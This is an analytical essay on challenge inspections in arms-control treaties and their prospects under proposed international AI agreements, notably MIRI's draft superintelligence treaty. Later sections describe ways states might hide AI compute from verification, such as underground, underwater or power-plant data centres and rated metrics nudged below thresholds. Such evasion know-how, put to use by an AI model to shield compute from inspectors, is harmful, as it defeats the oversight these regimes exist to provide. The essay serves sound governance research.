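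Russia stopped admitting inspectors under the treaty in December 2007, during a dispute over NATO's enlargement and a revised version of the text. It withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members suspended participation in response.

The Vienna Document still exists, but it failed in the most important case. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity, which gave Russia 48 hours to explain the troops massed on Ukraine's borders. Russia gave no explanation, did not attend the meeting that followed, and invaded on 24 February. It later stopped supplying its annual military data.

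### Counting each other's missiles

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so neither side had the right to inspect the other under the treaty when the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

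Under New START, the later treaty on long-range weapons, each side had 18 inspections a year and could use up to ten of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Inspectors named the base only after landing at an agreed airport, and the host had to take them there within a day. At a missile base, they picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect secret details, but the number had to be visible, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains.

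An inspector who counts four warheads on one missile learns nothing directly about the hundreds of others, but the host does not know in advance which missile the inspector will choose. If the host has declared four warheads on each missile and secretly loaded six on a tenth of them, one random choice has a 10% chance of exposing the violation, and ten visits have about a 65% chance. The visits could therefore discourage large-scale cheating without any intelligence about a particular missile.

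Both countries used their full allowance of inspections in each of the treaty's first nine years. They had technical disputes, but the United States regularly reported that Russia was keeping to the limits.

In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections because of the pandemic. Russia refused when the United States tried to restart them in 2022, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty over American support for Ukraine, according to NTI. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* dates Russia's formal notice, which covered data exchanges as well as inspections, to 28 February.

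That month Steven Pifer, an arms control specialist at Stanford University, warned that a longer gap would "raise questions about the ability to deter cheating", as Kelemen (2023) reported for NPR. His concern was reasonable, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a later assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". The United States could not check because it had no inspectors on Russian bases. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended, but without verification. New START expired the following February with no replacement.

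### The nuclear agency's special inspections

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have agreements that let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Since the early 1970s, the standard agreement has also allowed the agency to request a special inspection if a government's information and explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency first consults the government, which must agree to any access to additional places. If the government refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can declare the access essential and urgent. The government must then comply, but the agency cannot enter by force.

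The agency has asked for special inspections in only two countries. Romania itself requested the first in 1992, after the fall of its Communist dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. Inspectors confirmed that a laboratory had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, far too little for a bomb. The Board reported the breach to the UN Security Council for information only. Romania's new leaders, like Syria's after 2024, could expose the old government's violations with little harm to themselves.

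North Korea's case was much more serious. It had told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite pictures showed two sites that might hold waste from this work. The agency asked to see both sites in February 1993, and the Board set a one-month deadline. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

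The Board referred the case to the Security Council in April. In May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production while putting off the question of the two sites. The agency never carried out the special inspection. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

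The request exposed a problem that routine inspections could not resolve and led to a freeze that lasted about eight years. But it also associated special inspections with crisis and refusal.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria that the United States later identified as an unfinished nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the ruins and allowed one IAEA visit in June 2008. The inspectors found uranium particles that Syria could not convincingly explain, and Syria refused to let them return. American officials said publicly that a special inspection was an option, but the IAEA did not ask for one.

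In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Because the Board reached its finding without a special inspection, there was less reason to request one and risk a refusal. But the agency still lacked access to three other places it suspected of links to the reactor, and special inspections were intended for such situations.

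### Access visits under the Additional Protocol

After Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, IAEA members wanted inspectors to see more than declared nuclear material. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that about 140 countries have since brought into force. It requires governments to declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines and some research, and gives inspectors "complementary access".

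Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, though two hours can be enough at a site they are already visiting. They have to give their reasons in writing, but these can be routine, such as checking that a nuclear site contains no undeclared material or that a closed laboratory is still closed. If they want to resolve an inconsistency, they usually give the government a chance to explain it first. The government can protect trade secrets and other sensitive information, much as managed access allows under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

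In recent years the agency has made roughly 100 to 150 of these visits a year. Most attract no public attention, so a government that admits inspectors to a university laboratory usually doesn't have to explain to journalists why it is suspected of building a bomb.

A request under the same procedure can also amount to an accusation, as it did in Iran. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two places where it suspected that undeclared nuclear activity had taken place years earlier. Iran refused, objecting that the agency's questions were based on material supplied by Israel. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and inspectors entered both places in August and September. Their samples contained uranium particles that Iran did not credibly explain. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol.

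The agency gained access about eight months late. The inspectors were looking for old traces, which can survive for years, so the delay mattered less than it would have in a search for canisters of nerve agent that a truck could carry away.

### Investigations by the UN Secretary-General

Any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack to the Secretary-General and ask for an investigation. The Secretary-General decides whether to send experts, so no government can veto the decision. The procedure grew out of the General Assembly's response to the yellow rain allegations, and the Assembly and the Security Council strengthened it in 1987 and 1988. It covers only the use of weapons, not their secret production or storage. Experts need permission from a government to enter its territory.

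Iran requested these investigations most often, during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. In March 1984 four specialists examined wounded Iranian soldiers and tested the contents of an unexploded bomb. They found mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and the nerve agent tabun. Further missions over the next four years confirmed more attacks. The missions had little effect on Iraq, whose aircraft gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja in March 1988.

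The Secretary-General sent two missions in 1992, one to Mozambique, where government soldiers had reported a chemical attack, and one to Azerbaijan, which had accused Armenian forces of using chemical weapons. Neither mission confirmed the charge. In Mozambique the experts arrived about two months after the incident, when there was little left to sample.

In March 2013 Syria's government asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate its claim that rebels had used chemical weapons at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. France and Britain then asked him to investigate other alleged attacks, which were embarrassing for Syria. The UN and Syria argued for almost five months about which places the team could visit, and the inspectors did not reach Damascus until 18 August.

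Three days later, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a few miles from their hotel. After more negotiation, the team entered the area on 26 August, interviewed survivors, took samples and measured the rockets. Its report of 16 September found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin. The mandate did not allow the team to name the attacker, but the team's measurements helped outsiders work out where some of the rockets had come from. Most governments, including Western ones, blamed the forces of Assad, who had requested the investigation to incriminate his enemies.

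The inspectors were in Damascus by luck when the attack happened. If it had happened in May, they would still have been waiting for permission to enter Syria.

### Thailand's charge against Cambodia

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. Under Article 8, a member can ask another for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can take the matter to a meeting of all the members. Before that meeting, either government can ask the Secretary-General to help settle the matter. At the meeting, a majority of those voting can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, which the accused government must admit.

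On 16 and 23 July 2025, mines wounded Thai soldiers patrolling near the disputed border with Cambodia. Thailand said Cambodian troops had recently laid the mines. Its ambassador in New York sent the Secretary-General a clarification request dated 24 July, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Thailand's Responses under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2025). Fighting between the two armies broke out the same day, so the request could do little further harm to relations.

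Thailand sent further questions on 22 August, bringing the number of incidents they covered to four. Six days later its ambassador showed the Secretary-General what he described as video of Cambodian soldiers arming and planting mines. Cambodia sent a written clarification, which did not satisfy Thailand. In a reply at the members' meeting in Geneva that December, Thailand said that nobody had used Article 8 before (Delegation of Thailand, 2025). It had also asked about two new incidents.

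Cambodia denied laying any mines. In his *Statement* (2025), Ambassador Dara In told the meeting that the explosions had happened on Cambodian territory and that Thailand had collected its evidence without giving Cambodia or neutral experts access to the sites. He also argued that Article 8 obliges a member to consult the other government directly before sending a clarification request. Iran, China and Russia have made a similar argument about challenge inspections.

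Article 8 does not clearly make consultation a condition. Thailand says it had tried every bilateral channel, though it sent its request only eight days after the first explosion. Cambodia's objection to the evidence is stronger. Many old mines remain along the border, so the case depends on whether these mines were new, and the best evidence is in ground that Thailand controls. Thailand replied that observers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had confirmed the mines were freshly laid.

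The convention also has a Committee on Cooperative Compliance, which tries to settle doubts through friendly talks. Its members in 2025 were Belgium, Germany, Japan, Peru and Cambodia. The committee met the Thai and Cambodian ambassadors separately, but its *Activities and Priorities for Implementation 2025-2026* reports no finding.

In a *Statement* (2025) to the meeting on 5 December, Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, asked for the Secretary-General's help in setting up an independent fact-finding mission and said seven Thai soldiers had lost legs. Mine Action Review's *Thailand* reports that, according to Thailand, the mines had injured 13 soldiers by February 2026. That month Cambodia's mine authority again denied laying new mines, according to AKP's *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments* (2026).

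On 3 December 2026, a year after Thailand's request, Cambodia told the treaty's members that it would cooperate with any mission under Article 8, but complained that Thailand had acted as accuser, investigator and judge. It also warned that the evidence might no longer be reliable because Thailand had held it for so long. The Cambodian news outlet CEN, which reported the speech, did not mention any mission having gone to the border.

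Thailand therefore got an answer and a public hearing, but apparently no independent investigation. Its request still shows that a government will use a formal compliance article against a neighbour.

### Which features go with use?

The procedures differ in who starts them and in how much the host can resist.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Reason needed? | Can the host refuse? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
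| Stockholm Document | Any member | Yes, but the host could not contest it | Not within its quota | About 30 inspections, 1987–89 |
| Vienna Document | Any member | No | Not within its quota, barring emergencies | Roughly 100 or more inspections and visits a year before the pandemic |
| Conventional forces treaty | Any member | No | Not at declared sites within its quota | Several thousand inspections |
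| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Either side | No | No | Up to 20 a year for each side, 1988–2001 |
| New START | Either side | No | No | 328 inspections, 2011–20 |
| Special inspection | The IAEA | Yes | Not once the Board calls access essential | Romania accepted, North Korea refused |
| Access visit | The IAEA | Yes, often an ordinary one | Not outright | Roughly 100–150 a year |
| Secretary-General's investigation | Any UN member | Yes, a suspected attack | Yes | Several in the 1980s, two in 1992, one in 2013 |
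| Mine treaty clarification request | Any member | Yes | It must answer; a mission needs a majority vote | Once, in 2025 |

These agreements also differ in what they control, who belongs to them and how easily inspectors can see a violation. Inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can find a hidden batch of nerve agent. Quota inspections mostly check figures at declared places, so their popularity does not prove that governments would use a quota to search secret laboratories.

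With that caution, frequent use is most closely associated with not having to accuse anyone. All four quota systems that required no reason were used frequently for years. Governments also used the Stockholm Document, which did require a reason, probably because of the quota. Everyone expected a few visits a year, and the host could not dispute the motive, so a request was little indication of how seriously the requesting government suspected the host.

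Reciprocity may help for a similar reason. Under New START, Russia was going to make its 18 visits regardless, so an American visit could not provoke an extra one. Yet the right to a challenge inspection is also reciprocal, and nobody has used it. The IAEA makes frequent access visits, although the countries it visits cannot inspect anyone in return. Reciprocity can also give a government a reason to stop allowing inspections. In August 2022, Russia said that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, and used this to justify closing its own bases to American inspectors.

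A neutral organisation can spare governments from making an accusation. In 1993 the IAEA made the request for a special inspection in North Korea, although American pictures supported it. But neutrality has not been enough to make special inspections common. The agency makes access visits all the time because they are a normal part of its work. It has asked for only two special inspections in half a century, because asking for one tells the world that its normal work has failed.

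Countries whose own people were hurt have been the most willing to accuse another state openly. Iran could show the UN's experts soldiers with burns, and Thailand had soldiers who had lost legs. These countries also control much of the evidence, so experts can start work without entering the accused country. But Britain had victims and samples after the Salisbury poisoning, as did Ukraine during the tear gas attacks, and neither demanded a challenge inspection.

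## Would states invoke a challenge inspection under an AI agreement?

No international agreement yet restricts the development of advanced AI in a way that inspectors could check. Researchers have proposed several, some with challenge inspections copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The most detailed proposal would let the United States or China veto an inspection of itself. Even without that veto, states would probably hesitate to request inspections for many of the reasons they do under the chemical treaty, although inspectors should find it easier to confirm a hidden data centre than a hidden batch of nerve agent.

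Governments have made few new agreements with inspections, on any subject, since the 1990s. AMC Insights (2026), a series from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has expired.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which published the draft in November 2025. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues expect it to threaten human extinction if companies build it with present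 methods, and they want to halt its development, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe.

The draft limits training, the computation that creates or changes an AI model. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (a trillion trillion), about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 operations and that limit would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Owners would have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared and monitored data centre. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide.

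A Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring, much as the Technical Secretariat does at the OPCW. An Executive Council would rank above it, with the same name as the OPCW's governing body but only two initial members, the United States and China. Other countries could join the agreement without joining the council.

In a conference version of their paper published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated that governments did not yet have the political will to sign an AI agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a crisis or near miss could change governments' minds.

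### From a suspicion to an inspection

Suppose American satellite pictures show heavy power lines running to a factory in China that seems to produce very little, and the United States suspects it is an undeclared data centre. Article XI of the draft would let the United States send China a clarification request, with copies to the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. China would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain the factory within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The drafters thought even five days might be too long for AI.

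If the answer were poor, the United States could request a challenge inspection under Article X. It could also request one immediately, because the article does not require a state to seek clarification first. An inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft's council could ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. The council could also act on the technical body's own analysis, without a request from any member.

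Once the council agreed, China would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time foreign officials could watch the factory and inspect people and vehicles as they left, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may not search people. Both China and the United States would have to approve the inspectors, whom the technical body would choose from lists prepared in advance. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

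The draft's 24-hour period looks much shorter than the one in the chemical weapons procedure, under which a government can have five days between learning the location and opening the site. But the 24 hours begin only when the draft's council calls for the inspection, and the council has no deadline for deciding. The draft also leaves open how long the inspectors may stay.

### The accused state's veto

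The draft's council can approve an inspection only by consensus. Nothing in the text stops an accused member from taking part in the decision, so China could block the inspection of the suspicious factory on its own. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it, and the accused state has no vote.

The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version of the treaty with different rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the council 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The website's *Article X* lets a majority approve a challenge inspection but keeps the 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 inspections a year. To block an inspection, China would need at least seven other members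 to withhold their support.

| Procedure | Who decides | When an inspection or investigation goes ahead | Can the accused stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | OPCW Executive Council, 41 members | Unless 31 vote to stop it | No |
| MIRI draft | The draft's Executive Council, at first two members | If every member agrees | Yes, if it is a member |
| Version on the book's website | A council of 15 | If eight approve | No |
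| Biological complaint | UN Security Council, 15 members | If nine approve and no permanent member vetoes | Yes, if it is a permanent member |

The MIRI draft therefore resembles the biological complaint procedure more than the chemical inspection it cites as its model. In the early 1980s, the United States chose not to take its charges to the Security Council, partly because it expected a Soviet veto. The prospect of a veto would also give it a reason not to request an inspection of China under the draft.

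Scher and colleagues say the council reflects geopolitical realities, since no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. Getting both to join may require giving each a veto. But both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which neither can block an inspection alone. If the draft kept its two-member council but adopted the convention's rule, the accused could not vote, and the other member alone could not reach the three-quarters majority needed to block an inspection. Each country would then have an automatic right to inspect the other up to 20 times a year, close to the 18 that New START allowed.

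According to the draft's commentary, challenge inspections are "a critical function", and without a credible threat of detection each side would fear that the other was cheating. The commentary doesn't discuss how the accused member's veto would weaken that threat, or mention that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. It cites the special inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency sought in North Korea but omits North Korea's refusal.

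The draft cautions that earlier treaties show only that a mechanism is feasible, not that it will work. That caution applies strongly to challenge inspections. Under the chemical treaty, governments have accepted a duty to admit challenge inspectors, but no government has sent them.

The draft's provision for independent verification comes closest to an answer. The United States and China would each judge compliance with their own intelligence services, so either could reach a conclusion despite a veto. But the veto would prevent neutral inspectors from testing that conclusion.

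### Force without a vote

Article XII of the draft lets a member that has credible evidence that any country or group is trying to build superintelligence take "protective actions" against it, including sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Force is meant to be a last resort after sanctions and other pressure, except in an emergency. The attacker must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat has gone.

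Under the draft, the council reviews a protective action but does not have to approve it beforehand. So the United States would need China's consent to inspect the factory but not to attack it. If the council later considered whether the attack was justified, the United States could use the consensus rule to block a finding against itself.

This arrangement could make the veto less useful to the accused. If China refused an inspection, Washington could cite the refusal as further evidence to justify sanctions or worse. China might then prefer to admit the inspectors, especially if the factory was innocent. But a request that might lead to an air strike would be far more alarming than one that might lead to a critical report. An attack by either country on the other could start a war between nuclear powers, so each might hesitate to take even the first formal step.

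Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that states would wait for the council's ruling before using force. But the accused state could veto that ruling too. A government already convinced of a violation might skip the inspection, as the United States, Britain and France did before they bombed the Barzah research centre in Syria in 2018.

### Challenge inspections in other proposals

Most other papers that recommend challenge inspections for AI say little about whether governments would request them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. It suggests short-notice inspections like those of the OPCW and warns that any inspection may depend on the suspected country's permission, but it doesn't mention that the OPCW has never conducted a challenge inspection.

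*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) correctly describes the three-quarters vote needed to stop a challenge inspection. But it also lists the authority to conduct these inspections among the powers that "have played crucial roles" in making past agreements effective. States have never used this authority, so it could have helped only by deterring violations, and the record does not show that it did.

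In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose letting members request challenge inspections of data centres suspected of exceeding a computing limit. They argue that the OPCW's combination of checks makes secret weapons programmes difficult to maintain without detection, although Syria maintained one for 11 years as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

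*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, and breaks verification into a series of smaller goals. The systems it considers include one that relies only on whistleblowers and another that relies only on intelligence agencies. Neither would require a government to request an inspection.

Several papers discuss whether inspections are possible, which is a separate question from whether a government would dare to request one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise visits to data centres as feasible today, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) says that physical access can often make up for technical methods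 that are not ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments may not sign an AI agreement unless they can tell whether others are complying.

### Finding a data centre and finding a computation

An inspector could be looking for undeclared chips or for a forbidden use of declared ones. Undeclared chips are easier to detect, because anyone who entered a suspicious factory and saw rows of servers and cooling equipment would recognise a data centre at once.

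That would reduce one of the main risks of requesting an inspection. In the earlier example of a suspected nerve agent plant, a confirmed violation had to be worth more than 40 units to justify a request, because inspectors had only a 40% chance of finding proof. If they had a 95% chance, as they might at a large data centre, the threshold would fall to about 11 units. The 95% figure is invented, but a building full of computers is harder to hide than a few drums of chemicals.

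Satellites can also provide evidence that a government can safely reveal. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. An article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy, also notes that data centres and their power sources are visible.

Smaller or better hidden sites would be harder to find. Wasil, Reed and colleagues describe how a country might put a data centre underground, place it inside a power plant or release its heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide undeclared computers on the sea floor, and notes that it is unclear whether this would work for the largest training runs.

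Forbidden use is harder to prove, because the same chips can run a permitted chatbot and train a banned model on the same day. The evidence would be in software and records, which an operator could delete or falsify. Missile inspectors could rely on physical measurements that independent experts could check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance, and that attempts to read a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence all experts would accept.

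According to an article in AMC Insights (2026), a chemical inspector can check whether sarin is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Hiring people who can make that judgment would be expensive. The article estimates that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The MIRI draft avoids some of this difficulty by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. Under the draft, anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove what the model can do. Research is still ambiguous, because one country might describe a project as work on medical AI while another saw a method for training general systems more cheaply. Scher (2025) acknowledged in a talk, *What Would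 it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that it is difficult to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI.

An accuser in such a case would risk the same outcome as Cuba's 1997 complaint about crop pests, when the members could not agree on the science. A request to look for an undeclared building full of chips would be much safer, so governments would probably use the procedure for hardware first, if they used it at all.

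### When the computers are faster than the inspectors

A training run can finish while diplomats are still exchanging letters. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limit they propose, and judge how hard each cluster would be to find.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach the training limit | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
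| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | Nearly 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

If the United States first asked for clarification and then for an inspection, six days could pass before inspectors entered the factory, even if the draft's council decided at once. A cluster of 10,000 chips could complete five forbidden training runs in that time. The inspectors could still find the undeclared chips and prove a violation, but they could not undo the training. Someone could also have already sent a copy of the new model elsewhere over the internet, which searching cars at the gate would not prevent.

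These times probably overstate the problem, because the limit is deliberately low. A run 100 times the limit would take nearly 12 days on 100,000 chips and almost four months on 10,000. Building a large data centre also takes far longer than exceeding the limit once it is running, so a country that saw one under construction could request an inspection before the chips were in use.

The problem is worse at a declared data centre that already has 100,000 chips and switches them from permitted work to forbidden training, because no challenge inspection could arrive in time. For these sites the draft relies mainly on continuous monitoring, including by inspectors already on site. It also concedes that detecting a new training run is much easier than checking whether an existing AI system is doing dangerous research. In August 2025 it said that existing systems did not obviously pose that problem,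 but warned that monitoring would become harder as AI improved.

### Two rivals with secrets to protect

The United States and China would have more to hide from each other at a data centre than most countries have at a fertiliser plant, because one data centre might hold military files, customers' private data and a company's most valuable models. Scher and Thiergart note that inspecting sensitive government data centres may be politically difficult.

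The MIRI draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to such sites and relies more on instruments. It recognises that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Like managed access under the chemical treaty, these protections would help an honest host keep its secrets but could also help a dishonest host hide a violation.

Other designs would let inspectors see less from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends visiting only the largest clusters and perhaps examining only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. These limits might persuade companies to accept inspectors, but the inspections would not help with a suspected undeclared site.

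Governments have let such worries block an agreement before. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections in their talks on banning nuclear tests, because the visits offered assurance but also opportunities for spying. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspectors.

Retaliation would also be easier than it is among the 193 members of the chemical treaty. If the United States demanded to inspect a Chinese data centre, China could demand to inspect an American one the next day. Each could make up to 20 such demands a year, if neither used its veto. Reciprocal inspections worked for years under New START because neither side had to give a reason for a visit. Under the draft, each request would carry an accusation, so a similar exchange could quickly become a quarrel. No source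 provides direct evidence of how the two governments would behave, but experience with the missile treaties suggests that the accusation would be a greater obstacle than the visits.

### Would higher stakes make states bolder?

A government that believed a rival was close to building something that could kill everyone would have a stronger reason to request an inspection than one worried about a few tonnes of nerve agent. Governments would not accept the limits in the MIRI draft unless they had reached that belief.

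High stakes might also make states less likely to leave the accusation to others. In a treaty with 193 members, a state can hope that another will request an inspection. Under the draft AI agreement, only the United States and China would have both the intelligence services and the council seats to press a case, so they could hardly count on a third state to do it. Each would also expect to suffer directly if the other cheated.

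There is some evidence that governments accept closer checks on more dangerous activities. In a treaty comparison in AMC Insights (2026), treaties dealing with high risks score on average about 14 points higher for verification than those dealing with low risks. The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear exception, scoring only about 19. However, these scores describe what treaties provide for, and states may not use those provisions.

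Higher stakes would also make a mistake more harmful. If inspectors entered the Chinese factory and found a badly run aluminium plant, the embarrassment might resemble that of the *Yinhe* search in 1993. But if Beijing believed that Washington was looking for an excuse to bomb China's computers, the damage could be much greater.

### Whistleblowers and secret evidence

An engineer who knew what was happening inside a facility could tell inspectors things that satellites can't detect. The MIRI draft would let such people report anonymously, forbid their employers and governments from punishing them, and require members to offer them and their families protection abroad. The draft estimates that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, with perhaps only hundreds critical to the most advanced work. If that is right, a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group,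 some of whom might share the fears behind the agreement.

An anonymous tip could let the technical body raise a suspicion without any government making an accusation. This would remove one drawback of a challenge inspection, although the draft's council would still have to approve the inspection.

But another part of Article X weakens these protections. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives that bears on compliance, without filtering it. It should withhold a whistleblower's name in most cases, but the contents of a report might be enough to identify its author. If only six engineers knew about a hidden cluster in China, the Chinese government could start questioning them without knowing which one had reported it.

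The same rule would discourage governments from sharing intelligence. An American report to the technical body about a secret Chinese project would also go to China. Carnegie and Carson found that governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more intelligence when the agency became better at protecting it. The draft's openness could therefore leave the technical body with less evidence on which to base an inspection.

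Even excellent evidence from an insider might not lead to a formal request. After Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, Britain and the United States chose private talks with Moscow. If an engineer defected from a secret AI project, Washington or Beijing would face a similar choice, and the veto in the draft would again be a reason to raise the matter privately.

### Where a first request might come

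A challenge inspection under the draft would be easiest to arrange in a country that neither the United States nor China wanted to protect. If both had satellite pictures of an undeclared data centre in a smaller member state, both would be worried, and they could share responsibility for the accusation. Neither would have to open its own secret sites, and the host would have no vote.

This is a guess about an agreement that does not exist. If it is right, the procedure could still be valuable, because even a small country might endanger everyone by building superintelligence. But the countries with the most advanced AI would be the least exposed to inspection. Other members might resent that, especially if the United States or China used its vote to shield an ally.

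## Could an AI agreement start checks without an accusation?

An AI agreement could start most checks on declared activity without an accusation. A check could begin when a measurement passes a threshold, a company reports an incident, a technical body decides to act, or a site is selected at random. No government would have to say that it suspects another. But a country can report false figures or hide a data centre, and someone may then have to accuse it.

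### A measured threshold

Members would agree on a threshold in advance and check any developer that passed it, without having to allege anything about the developer's intentions. The European Union's AI Act already works this way for computation. A general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as a possible systemic risk unless shown otherwise, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The draft superintelligence agreement sets its limit on training computation below that number.

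Governments may also want to track AI research automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems do themselves. If that share is high, AI could improve faster than regulators can respond. An agreement might, for example, require a check once the share passes 25%.

One company, Anthropic, has published such a figure. In September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate for August. Anthropic released it days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

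*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and listed about 15,000 tasks. It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, investigated how people and AI did each kind of work. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

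None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude led about 26% of it, and more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI. In February Claude had led less than 1%, so the whole increase could have happened between two reports under a treaty that required figures once a year.

The figure is useful to the public but would be a weak basis for a treaty. Anthropic chose the tasks and used its own models to investigate and rate, so those models may share blind spots. A rival that used its own model as the judge could get a different result for identical work. Anthropic also faced no penalty for a high number, whereas a company close to a treaty threshold would have a reason to report a low one.

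Small changes in ratings could be enough to avoid the check. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. A company that persuaded itself to rate four of those one step lower would fall just under the 25% threshold.

A threshold based on the speed of progress would be no easier to apply. In August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It has also estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. If staff were four times as productive, Anthropic's reasoning would imply that doubling progress requires a gain of about 40 times,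 while Redwood's author guesses that making labour about five times faster would be enough. Two inspectors using the same survey could therefore disagree about whether a company was far from the threshold or almost at it.

Tests of what models can do become less useful as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research automation have saturated, meaning models score too well for the results to tell them apart.

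### When somebody disputes the number

Outside reviewers can catch some of these errors. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to February posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of other evidence, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company's staff survey was small and poorly framed, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no".

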